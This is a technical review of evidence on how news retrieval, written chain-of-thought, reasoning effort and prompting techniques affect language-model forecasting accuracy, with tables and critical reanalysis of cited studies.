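Larger models make similar mistakes. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) put 150 prediction-market questions, 25 in each of six categories, to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then asked the questions again with up to ten news snippets for each, all from before the question's creation date. Newer models have since replaced all four.

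Some of the study's Brier scores cannot be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, but its Brier score on them was 0.40. If a model's probabilities agree with its yes-or-no answers, each correct answer contributes at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could be at most 0.34. The model probably gave its confidence in its own answer, as in the Kalshi study. The share of correct answers is a safer measure. The table pools the four models, for 100 answers per category.

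| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |

Overall, the models gave 382 correct answers out of 600 without news and 373 with it. GPT-5 gained five correct answers with the news, and the other three models each lost between three and six. Changes this small could be due to chance, and the larger changes within categories are each based on only 25 questions. The study provides some evidence that news can mislead a capable model, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

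Karkar and Chopra describe three ways this happened. In the first, the question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, the model put the probability at 0.34 because the index was near 6,000 and few trading days remained. It then read that the index was "flirting with 6000", that there had been record highs and that strategists had raised their targets to 6,100. It raised the probability to 0.54, which changed its answer from no to yes. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias. The level of the index was useful information, but the excitement in the headlines added little, and a forecast from the last known value would have stayed below one-half.

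Rumours had a similar effect on a question about whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model first predicted no with 0.85 confidence, citing precedent. Given headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it predicted yes with 0.65 confidence. The question required tariffs above 150% to be in force by the deadline. The headlines reported only a possible rise, and a rise to exactly 150% would not have counted.

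Another question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The model answered correctly without search results. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to a wrong answer about trade-show registration.

This study's pipeline had no relevance filter. One might have removed the trucking articles, but it would have kept the tariff headlines because they were on topic. Karkar and Chopra chose these cases to illustrate the errors and don't report how often each type occurred.

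### Past frequencies against headlines and agents

If headlines can mislead, plain statistics about the past might serve a forecaster better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MIRAI, a benchmark in which a system predicts which kinds of events will occur between two countries on a given day, such as what Australia will do towards China on November 3, 2023. The system answers with a list of standard event codes, such as the one for making a public statement. The score, called F1, combines the share of predicted events that occurred with the share of actual events that the system predicted, and 100 is perfect.

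The benchmark's usual forecaster is an agent that writes a thought, calls a database function, reads the result and repeats, with three or four calls per question on average. Zhang and colleagues replaced this loop with a single lookup and a single answer, and varied what the lookup returned. One version returned only a table of how often each type of event had occurred between the two countries, which amounts to a base rate for that pair.

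| Model | Step-by-step agent | Past frequencies only | Headlines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5 | 40.0 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1 | 41.1 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.6 | 24.9 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.8 | 44.1 | 14.5 |

These are scores for predicting broad event types one day ahead. All four models did better with only the frequency table than as agents with access to the whole database. For GPT-4o-mini, a single lookup also used about 10% as many tokens as running it as an agent. Headlines alone were nearly useless, partly because the models struggled to translate them into event codes.

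Adding headlines to the statistics gave mixed results. Llama 8B fell from about 35 to about 28, while GPT-4o-mini rose from between 41 and 43 to nearly 44. The study's abstract describes the effect of headlines as negative, which oversimplifies these results.

Zhang and colleagues then gave each model everything its agent had looked up, with or without the thoughts the agent had written along the way, and asked for an answer in one step. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.8 on the more detailed event codes without the thoughts and 27.3 with them. For Llama 70B, the thoughts made little difference. So the agents had usually found useful data, but the thoughts made the smaller models' answers worse.

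MIRAI favours simple statistics, however, because countries issue statements and hold meetings all the time, and a system that repeats the most common past events will often be right. The models named the most frequent past event in 60–80% of cases. For a one-off event, there may be no past frequencies to look up. The scores in the table also come from only 100 questions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

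### Comparing search services

Metaculus has tested search on live questions with more capable models. In its *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (2025), bots that used the news service AskNews forecast better than bots that used its competitors Exa or Perplexity. But, as Wilson and Bash explain, the Exa bot relied on GPT-4o to choose the searches and filters and to summarise the results, so a weakness in any of these steps would have made Exa look worse.

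The advantage did not last. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that across three tournaments in 2025, no service had a statistically significant lead, and the winner changed from season to season.

The spring 2026 tournament included eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search set-ups, including one that did no research. Scores were relative to other bots, with zero as the average. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.47 points per question, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.04 to 8.99. The bot using AskNews came second with 3.23, and its interval overlapped with the no-research bot's and with those of all but three of the others.

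Searching may still help, since the intervals are wide enough to include a sizeable benefit. Because the bots answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would be a more sensitive test than checking whether their intervals overlap. But a benefit as large as the answer-in-prompt figures suggest should have been visible.

Using several services might matter more than choosing the best one. In a fall 2025 survey of 39 bot makers, the number of research sources correlated with tournament score at 0.42. Prize winners averaged 1.75 sources, compared with 1.00 for the rest. But winners also made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, so the extra sources may only reflect more elaborate systems. In the spring 2026 survey, Metaculus found no bot feature that correlated significantly with score after correcting for 33 tests.

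Metaculus recommends letting a model search repeatedly, which seems to contradict the MIRAI result. Its main evidence is an experiment with the AIA Forecaster, a system that combines several agents' forecasts, in which repeated searching beat a single search on ForecastBench questions. The tasks may explain the difference, because on MIRAI the right table to look up is known in advance. On an open question, the first article may mention a court hearing that nobody thought to search for, and a system that can search again can then look up the date.

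### How leakage flatters retrieval

The ForecastBench experiment used questions that had already resolved, so answers could leak through the search tool as well as through the model's training data. Leakage through training data can help the versions with and without search alike. In the MIRAI study, for example, the Llama models' training data ran to December 2023, a month past the test questions, but the agents and the single-lookup versions shared that advantage. An article that reports the outcome reaches only the version with search, so all the improvement it produces looks like a benefit of retrieval.

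Even a small leak can make retrieval appear to improve forecasts. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.20 without search, and articles that don't reveal the outcome don't improve it. If one question in ten comes with an article that does reveal the outcome, and the model scores 0.01 on those questions, its average falls to 0.181, an apparent improvement of almost 10%.

The share of leaked search results can also understate the problem. The AIA Forecaster's developers put that share at 1.65%. If a system read 20 results per question and leaks occurred at random, about 28% of questions would include at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, so the true share of affected questions would be lower, but it could still be well above 1.65%. A system that searches repeatedly reads more results and is more likely to find a leak, so a test on old questions may favour it because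 of leaks rather than better forecasting.

Filtering articles by date does not fully prevent leaks of later information. Karkar and Chopra set the search tool to return only articles from before each question's creation date, but it still returned some later ones, which they removed. Metaculus doubts an earlier claim that an AI system had beaten the human crowd on 177 old questions, in part because Google may have misdated some of the retrieved articles. Even correctly dated articles can leak information if a search engine ranks them by what readers later found important.

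Lu and Zhang guarded against leakage more strictly. The publication dates in their database were unreliable, ranging from 1995 to 2029, so they dated each page by when a crawler first saved it. They then checked 10,000 retrieved articles and found none from after the forecast date. Leakage is therefore unlikely to have contributed to their negative result for retrieval, since it would have improved the scores.

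Questions about the future avoid this problem, because no article can report an outcome that has not happened. Metaculus cites one live test in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high. This appears to be the AIA Forecaster's trial on 64 prediction markets, where the full system scored 0.100. If so, it would have scored about 0.36 without search, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%. News clearly helped that system, but a score of 0.36 also means that the version without search was badly overconfident, which accounts for part of the difference. A fairer test would have let that version fall back on base rates.

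## What happens when the written reasoning is removed

A model writes its chain of thought from information it already has, so removing that text doesn't deprive it of facts the way removing its search tool does. Such text can help only up to a mathematical limit, and experiments show how close models come to it.

### What writing can and cannot add

Let Y be the outcome of a question, X everything in the prompt, and W the model's weights, which store what it learned in training. The model writes a text Z from X and W, making some random choices of words that have nothing to do with the outcome. Anyone who already has X and W, and can work out everything they imply, learns nothing more about Y from Z:

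P(Y | X, W, Z) = P(Y | X, W)

The data-processing inequality puts this in terms of mutual information. I(Y; S) is the average amount by which knowing a source S reduces uncertainty about Y, and

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X, W)

so the text can't be more informative about the outcome than the prompt and weights it came from.

Suppose that ministers resign in 30% of the cases that share a prompt. In half its runs the model writes a gloomy analysis and forecasts 0.5, and in the other half it writes a reassuring one and forecasts 0.1. Ministers resign in 30% of cases after either kind of analysis, because only random sampling determined which one the model wrote. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.21 on these cases. The model scores 0.25, because each of its forecasts is 0.2 away from the 30% rate, which adds a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04.

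The inequality has a limited scope. If the model searches the web while reasoning, the results are new inputs, so the text can be more informative than the original prompt. A rationale can also tell human readers things the model learned in training, because they don't have W.

Even a forecaster that has X and W may be unable to use everything in them. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), and a hard question may need more than that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, which Xu and colleagues published in 2020, replaces mutual information with a measure that allows for such limits. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a particular forecaster can carry out. A rule f takes an input x and gives each outcome y a probability f[x](y), and it can also predict from no input, written ∅. The usable information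 in X is

I_V(X → Y) = min E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)] − min E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

where each minimum is over the rules in V. Each term is the average penalty of the forecaster's best rule, without the input and then with it. If V contains every possible rule, the result is ordinary mutual information.

The 2020 paper gives the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. They contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but a reader can't use it until someone decrypts them. Decryption is pure computation, and it creates usable information without adding mutual information.

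Suppose two space agencies will launch a joint mission only if they choose the same rocket. Each picks one of two rockets at random, and the prompt reports both choices. A forecaster that can use only one of the choices can do no better than predict a 50% chance of a launch. For that forecaster, the prompt contains 0 bits of usable information, although it contains 1 bit of mutual information with the outcome. If an earlier step writes down whether the choices match, the same forecaster can use that sentence, and its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.

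Usable information is never negative on average, because the best rule can always ignore the input. Real models don't always follow the best rule. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the measure can be negative for a single case, meaning the model would have done better without the input. A model's own chain of thought can also make its predictions worse.

So in theory, written reasoning could help, hurt or make no difference. It should help most when the model's immediate answer leaves a lot of the prompt unused.

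### Making a forecaster answer at once

Sarfati and colleagues measured the effect of removing the written reasoning in July 2026, using Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model related to the 8B model in their retrieval analysis. After each prompt they inserted an empty reasoning block and the opening of the answer field, so the model had to answer immediately. They ran every question ten times this way and ten times with the usual chain of thought. The prompts were otherwise the same, so the model had the same evidence in both conditions.

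The evaluation used 302 ordinary test questions and two other sets drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage that differ from the training questions in theme and format.

| | Test questions | Al Jazeera, late 2025 | Al Jazeera, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer matches the usual one | 67% | 64% | 56% |
| Rank correlation of stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

On two-thirds of the test questions, the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. Its stated confidence also hardly changed. The questions kept nearly the same order from least to most confident (rank correlation 0.90), and average confidence showed no systematic shift.

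Chance probably explains part of the disagreement on the other third. These models' answers often vary between runs even when they reason every time. The 8B model gave its most common answer in 66% of runs at the lowest randomness setting and in 30% at the highest. Comparing two batches of reasoned answers would show how much of the 33% reflects the reasoning.

Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by 1.9 percentage points, or about six questions in 302, and by less on the Al Jazeera sets. The effect on the score is similarly small. Under the scoring rule in this dataset's prompts, an answer stated with confidence p scores −(1 − p)² if it is right and −1 − p² if it is wrong, so turning a wrong answer into a right one adds 2p. At a confidence of 0.5, which is typical for the 8B model, 1.9 points of accuracy add 0.019 to an average score that can range from −2 to 0.

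The gain is so small because reasoning rarely corrected the model's wrong immediate answers. It corrected 4% of them, left 72% unchanged, and replaced about 24% with a different wrong answer. About two-thirds of the immediate answers were wrong, so corrections alone should have added between two and three percentage points. The net gain was a little lower, presumably because reasoning also changed a few right answers to wrong ones.

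The model's immediate answer is a set of candidates, each with a probability. In most cases where the top candidate was wrong, the right answer wasn't among the candidates, so reasoning couldn't select it. On 67% of questions, reasoning concentrated probability on the candidate that was already most likely. In the theory's terms, the model had already used nearly all the information it would get from the prompt.

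### When reasoning is worth its cost

The spread of probability across candidate answers also roughly indicates which questions are worth reasoning about. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and calculated the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. H is 0 when one answer has all the probability and about 2.1 when eight answers share it equally. They then divided the test questions into thirds.

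| Spread of immediate answers | Accuracy at once | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps in the middle third and barely helps in the high third. But the gain is four points in both, and each third contains only about 100 questions, so the table doesn't support that distinction. The three gains also average more than 3 points, not 1.9, perhaps because the two analyses counted correct answers differently. The large differences in accuracy between the thirds are much better supported. Only 5% of prompts in the high third contained the right answer, compared with 16% in the low third. The researchers suggest, but did not test, searching for more evidence on such questions instead of reasoning for longer.

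They tested a small classifier that used the immediate candidates to decide whether the model should answer at once or reason first. This cut the generated text by 30–47% and kept accuracy within about one point of always reasoning, so up to nearly half of the written analysis made little difference to accuracy.

### Reasoning that is never written down

A model that answers immediately has still processed the question, the instructions and usually five news articles through dozens of layers before producing its first word. It may compare candidates or weigh evidence in those layers without writing anything down. Before the 8B model had written anything, the same team could partly predict whether it would be right by using probes to measure its internal activity. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of writing the reasoning out, which could be zero even for a model that reasons a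 great deal.

Removing the written reasoning may understate its contribution to accuracy. The developers of these forecasters used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each question and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. Months of training with written reasoning could have improved the model's immediate answers too, in which case the reasoning contributed to accuracy even though removing it later reduces accuracy only slightly. The test could also overstate the contribution, because the model normally reasons before it answers and an empty reasoning block is unfamiliar. Its immediate answers might be better if its developers had trained it to give them.

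The questions may favour immediate answers because they ask for a name, place or short phrase, such as the court where a rapper will have his first hearing. Written reasoning may help more on questions that take several steps, like the one about the treaty that must pass three votes. The experiment also tested only one family of models, in a version with 32 billion parameters, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to much larger models.

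### What the no-traces ablation compares

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) does not supply the missing evidence on probabilities. It reports a Brier score of 0.1476 for an ablation called "no reasoning traces", against 0.1517 for the raw forecasts, but the comparison does not measure whether forecasts improve when the reasoning is removed.

Yuan and colleagues' system has two stages. First, GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts a question and about six related ones, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. A second, smaller model then reads all these forecasts and their rationales and gives a corrected probability. They trained this corrector on earlier questions to improve its Brier score and to make related forecasts consistent. The ablation hides the rationales from the corrector but leaves GPT-5.1's reasoning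 unchanged.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One GPT-5.1 forecast | 0.1517 |
| Corrector, sees probabilities only | 0.1476 |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | 0.1417 |
| Corrector, sees probabilities and rationales | 0.1375 |

Adding a trained corrector improves the score from 0.1517 to 0.1476, and letting it read the rationales improves it further to 0.1375. The second improvement, of 7%, is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), which is good evidence that the text contains something another model can use.

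This result is weaker evidence for the value of analysis, because the rationales also contain facts from GPT-5.1's searches, and the corrector can't search. Each related question prompts its own search, so the corrector may benefit from several sets of news. Giving it ten rationales for the same question scored 0.1382, about as good as giving it rationales for related questions. Testing a version that passed on the retrieved facts without the arguments would show whether the facts or the arguments help.

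Averaging ten forecasts, which doesn't require reading any rationales, achieved about 70% of the full system's improvement. The remaining difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

GPT-5.1 was prompted to give the probability first, then a brief explanation, then factors for and against. If it wrote the fields in that order, the explanations could not have influenced the probabilities they accompanied, although they were still useful to the corrector. Unseen reasoning before the output could have influenced the probabilities.

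### Longer reasoning and overconfidence

Researchers can also vary the amount of reasoning instead of removing it. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The reports label such statements with the experts' confidence, from low to very high. The models had to identify each statement's label without seeing it.

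Lacombe and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly large thinking budgets. The gains in accuracy soon shrank, then accuracy fell, and the model increasingly overestimated the experts' confidence. At its best budget it got 45.0% right, the same as the older Gemini 1.5 Pro without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right, and 89.3% with a search tool.

This task tests whether models match confidence labels that experts had already chosen, not whether they can forecast, so "calibration" here means agreeing with the experts. The jump to 89.3% is less impressive than it looks because the labels appear in public reports right after the statements. A search can therefore find the answer itself, as it can when outcomes leak into tests on past questions. The study supports the modest claim that more thinking did not make up for missing information and made a model more confident.

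*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same side effect with proper probabilities. It tested models on 87 kinds of decision, from spotting phishing emails to forecasting. Allowing the open model Qwen3.8-27B up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its Brier score got worse, from 0.391 to 0.430 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model's average confidence in its chosen option rose from 81% to 97%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy roughly doubled, from 11 to 22 points.

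This may be due to how Chen and colleagues obtained the probabilities. For open models, they used the probability the model gave each answer label as its next token. Once a chain of thought has concluded that the answer is B, the next label is almost certain to be B, even if the argument was weak. In Eternis-Forecaster, reasoning similarly concentrated probability on one candidate but did not change the confidence that the model stated in words. A developer who reads probabilities from the model's tokens after it has reasoned will therefore probably need to recalibrate them.

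Very short reasoning was worse than none for some models. With a limit of 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.3%, though it recovered with higher limits. These are averages over all 87 tasks, of which forecasting is only a small part.

Numerical forecasts show a related trade-off, in which a thinking step can help a model find a pattern but can also make it overconfident. In *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026), a model without thinking continued a straight line and missed an abrupt change in a series, but with thinking it found the change. On another series, thinking made every sampled forecast follow one repeating pattern, while the forecasts without thinking varied more and represented the uncertainty better.

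### A lot of reasoning and nothing to read

*Forecast-Dojo* instead removed the evidence and kept reasoning at or near its highest setting. It gave twelve models questions from Polymarket, most with more than two possible outcomes, and no research tools. Scores again run from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.650, and four of the twelve did worse than equal probabilities.

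With search, article reading and a code tool, all twelve models improved, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 0.554 (lower is better). The average for models without tools stayed close to 0.77 as an event approached, because their prompts contained no information about what had happened in the meantime. Models with tools improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third.

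This is roughly what the data-processing inequality predicts, since a model can't learn recent news by reasoning alone. The developers chose questions for which their news archive held enough evidence, which favours the tools. They also didn't test the models with reasoning switched off, so the results don't show how much reasoning added once the models had the evidence.

### Models trained to reason about outcomes

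The best case for written reasoning comes from models trained with rewards for correct predictions. This training could teach a model to write reasoning that improves its forecasts, whereas an ordinary model only writes something that resembles an analysis.

*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning before and after the model was trained on forecasting. Before training, it mostly summarised recent events. Afterwards, it linked current signals to the event in question and used simple statistical ideas, such as assuming that an unusual value will drift back towards the average. A measure of how often it used an explicit forecasting model rose from 0.25 to 0.96. Its forecasts also became more accurate, but training could have improved the forecasts and the prose separately.

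*Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) tests whether written reasoning affects forecast accuracy. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model, Time-R1, to reason before predicting the next values in a series. They then replaced its reasoning with text it had written about a different series, or rewrote the reasoning to reverse its conclusions, so that a rising trend became a falling one. Both changes increased the errors on all three reported datasets, as did training a version to answer without reasoning.

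The tests with swapped and reversed text show that Time-R1 used what it had written, but not that the original text helped, because misleading text can hurt a model that would have done well with no text. The version without reasoning is a better comparison, and it did worse than the version with reasoning. Writing should help most on tasks with many dependent steps, such as predicting a long row of numbers.

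The gains are less consistent for judgments expressed in words. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to predict which research ideas would succeed. On a test set from another team, the version trained to answer directly was right 63% of the time. Of four versions trained to reason, with rewards for correct answers, two did worse (56% and 62%) and two did better (66% and 67%), so the details of the training mattered as much as whether the model was trained to reason.

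Reasoning had mixed effects on models that weren't trained with rewards for correct forecasts. Asking Llama 3.1 to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%, while Qwen3's built-in thinking mode raised accuracy by about five points. GPT-5 improved with each increase in its thinking budget, but by less each time. Eternis-Forecaster, which was trained with such rewards, shows that this training doesn't guarantee a large benefit from reasoning when the model answers.

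### Low and high effort in frontier models

The leading models of 2026 let users set how much they reason, so comparing effort levels is easy, but the results are harder to interpret. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 Polymarket questions. An ordinary agent, which alternates between thinking and searching, did much worse at low effort. The same model's performance fell much less in a more structured scaffold.

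*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests how well models forecast events in simulated worlds, found a similar pattern. The models' average excess loss was 0.47 at the vendors' default reasoning settings and 0.65 at the lowest ones. In one part of the test, the smaller reasoning models GPT-5 Mini and o4-mini gave noticeably more erratic forecasts at the lowest setting. The paper cautions that the two sets of forecasts came from separate runs, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning effort alone.

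*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for uncertain numerical estimates at three levels of reasoning effort and found no significant relationship between effort and either the size of the errors or the quality of the stated uncertainty. GPT-5.2 improved from low to medium effort but no further. Results depended more on the model than on how long it reasoned. Some of the low-effort scores are also misleading, because DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its allowance before answering in 89% of cases and the questions it did answer tended to be easier.

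These results suggest that cutting reasoning to a minimum can make a frontier forecaster less accurate, and that raising it from medium to high makes little difference. The benefit of reasoning could therefore be larger than the 1.9 points in the forced-answer experiment, particularly for an agent that has to plan its own research. But the number of searches in Cao and colleagues' test also changed with the effort setting, so the low-effort agent may have done badly because it found less information. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to save the articles found at high effort, give them to the model at every setting, and compare the forecasts.

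## Prompts, forecasting techniques and structured procedures

Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate, break a question into parts and argue both sides before settling on a probability. A developer can prompt a model to do the same in a sentence or two. In the forced-answer experiment, one forecaster's usual written reasoning helped little, but a better method of reasoning might help models more.

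### An early test with PaLM 2

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested these techniques on Google's PaLM 2, using 78 questions from a prediction market for Google employees. All three techniques made the forecasts worse. The Brier score rose from 0.122 with a basic prompt to 0.155 when the model argued both sides, 0.156 when it started from base rates and 0.190 when it broke the event into steps.

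When Pratt and colleagues asked for forecasts with and without a rationale, the rationales raised the probabilities. Most of the events did not happen, so higher probabilities usually meant worse scores. They conclude that the basic prompt did well because of PaLM 2's leaning towards "no" rather than any ability to forecast.

That explanation is only partly right. The reported figures imply that about a quarter of the events happened, so a constant forecast of 0.25 would have scored about 0.19. The basic prompt did much better, which requires some ability to distinguish events that happened from those that did not. The explanation also doesn't fit the base-rate prompt, which scored about the same as the basic prompt on events that did not happen (0.053 against 0.050) but worse on events that did (0.455 against 0.341). The base-rate prompt therefore mostly lowered probabilities that should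 have been high.

### Thirty-eight prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, and gave the models no news. The control prompt asked only for a probability. Another 37 prompts each added one idea, such as a forecasting technique, a superforecaster persona or the offer of a tip.

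The table shows the largest effects. A negative change is an improvement. The p-values are corrected for the number of prompts, because one or two of 37 useless prompts would look significant by chance.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Corrected p | Average forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | 0.453 | 0.185 |
| Think in frequencies | −0.019 | 0.022 | 0.427 | 0.202 |
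| Base rate first | −0.016 | 0.036 | 0.428 | 0.207 |
| Reason step by step | −0.016 | 0.086 | 0.435 | 0.221 |
| State a general principle | −0.015 | 0.036 | 0.455 | 0.200 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.025 | 0.036 | 0.476 | 0.250 |
| Propose several answers, then select | +0.028 | 0.010 | 0.470 | 0.224 |

These simple tests treat four models' answers to the same question as independent, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are. In the study's main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and models, no prompt significantly improved the forecasts, and the Bayesian and propose-and-select prompts still made them significantly worse. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompting does very little.

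But the main analysis may not compare the prompts with the control. Its 37 estimates average almost exactly zero, and nearly all of them are about 0.005 higher than the simple differences in the table. Both results would be expected if the analysis had compared each prompt with the average prompt. A prompt that beat the control could then have an estimate near zero if most of the others beat the control too. The study therefore does not rule out a small benefit from base rates and frequencies. The largest improvement, 0.019, is about 9% of the control's score.

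The last column helps explain the harm done by the Bayesian prompt, which told models to start with a prior and update it. The variance of the errors, which is part of any Brier score, can be written as

Var(p) + Var(o) − 2 Cov(p, o)

where Var is the variance of the forecasts p or the outcomes o, and Cov is their covariance. Spreading the forecasts out therefore costs accuracy unless they also follow the outcomes more closely. The Bayesian prompt increased the variance by 0.028, about as much as the score worsened, so the bolder forecasts contained little extra information. Reasoning step by step also increased the variance, by 0.015, but the score improved. In that case the extra spread must have followed the outcomes to some degree.

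In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the techniques that had scored best in the first study, and others came from published forecasting systems or automatic prompt-writing tools. The best prompt, which combined all the techniques borrowed from human forecasters, improved the score by 0.017, but no improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Combining "base rate first" with step-by-step reasoning improved the score by only 0.007, less than half of what either had gained alone. Because these techniques were chosen for their results on the same questions, their combinations should have had an advantage, so luck probably accounts for part of the earlier gains.

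A prompt written by superforecasters did worst. The model had to estimate the odds of the event, then estimate them again if each of two or three related statements were true, and then give a final forecast. Forecasts made with this prompt averaged 50%, and their score was 0.016 worse than the control's.

These models date from 2024 and had no news to analyse, so the instructions could only help them use what they remembered. The control prompt also didn't forbid reasoning, and o1 reasons before answering whatever the prompt. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models had news articles, and asking for the forecast as a story made it less accurate even though the articles were the same. A prompt can evidently make a model use its evidence less well, whether or not it can also help.

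### Searching for a better prompt automatically

People may be bad at writing prompts for models. Wilson had a program generate variants of Metaculus's standard prompt and score them on 112 questions. The program repeatedly altered and combined the best ones until it had tried 100. The best-scoring variants relied heavily on arguing for and against each forecast. Wilson then compared them with the standard prompt on 230 other questions, using the same news service for research.

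The questions were still open, so the score treats the human crowd's forecast as the true probability. Always answering 50% scores 0, and repeating the crowd's forecast scores 38.8.

| Model | Standard prompt | Better of the top two new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, improved the most. Its forecasts had been less accurate than answering 50% to every question, so a prompt that only moved them closer to 50% could have produced much of the improvement. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons by default, did not improve.

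Agreement with the crowd did not carry over to live questions, where the results were mixed. In fall 2025, according to Metaculus, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points per question with the new prompt and 4.71 with the standard one, over about 350 questions. In spring 2026, the version with the new prompt came seventh among Metaculus's 65 in-house bots, ahead of several newer models, and no GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt made the top twelve.

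Models don't seem able to find better methods by reviewing their own mistakes. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia had nine models study their forecasting results and rewrite their prompts, but the models did not improve.

### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

A program can also enforce a procedure at every step instead of describing it once in a prompt. Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) presents such a system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which mostly uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

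1. The system starts with a probability of 0.5 and no evidence.
2. The model chooses an action, such as a web search, and fills in a form called the belief state. The form holds a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. The model also explains why its belief changed.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result and the new belief state to the prompt.
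4. The model repeats this up to ten times, or until it submits a forecast.
5. The program runs the whole process five times, averages the forecasts and recalibrates the average.

One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model lowered its forecast from 0.5 to 0.05 on the basis that attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the forecast to 0.65 after reading about the US president's executive order and Google's change to its maps. Several more searches did not change the forecast. The model then found that WorldAtlas uses static images, which take years to update, and it submitted 0.28. The name did not appear in time. The other four runs missed the detail about static images, and the average of the five forecasts was 0.57.

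Despite the system's name, nothing in this loop calculates Bayes' rule. The model reads the evidence and writes down a new number.

To average the runs, the program converts each probability to log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and takes the mean. It can then shrink the result towards 0.5:

p̂ = σ(α × average of logit(pₖ))

Here σ converts log-odds back to a probability, and α is between 0 and 1. If four runs give 0.1 and one gives 0.8, the ordinary average is 0.24 and the log-odds average is about 0.19. With α at 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.32. The program lowers α when the runs disagree, because disagreement suggests none of them is reliable.

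Recalibration uses a method called Platt scaling:

p(calibrated) = σ(a × logit(p̂) + b + δ)

The program estimates a, b and δ from other questions with known outcomes. If a is 0.5 and the other terms are zero, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The term δ varies by question source, so the program can correct overconfidence on Polymarket without changing its forecasts about the weather.

### What each part of the system added

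Murphy tested the system on 400 resolved ForecastBench questions, split evenly between market questions and data questions. The table uses ForecastBench's index, on which higher is better and always forecasting 0.5 scores 50. The last column gives the market results as Brier scores. Only the version that repeats market prices had access to them.

| Version | Data questions | Market questions | Brier score, market questions |
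|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.8 | 77.1 | 0.052 |
| No belief state | 58.2 | 74.6 | 0.065 |
| No web search | 61.1 | 68.7 | 0.098 |
| All searches sent at once | 51.9 | 78.7 | 0.045 |
| Medium instead of high thinking | 61.7 | 77.5 | 0.051 |
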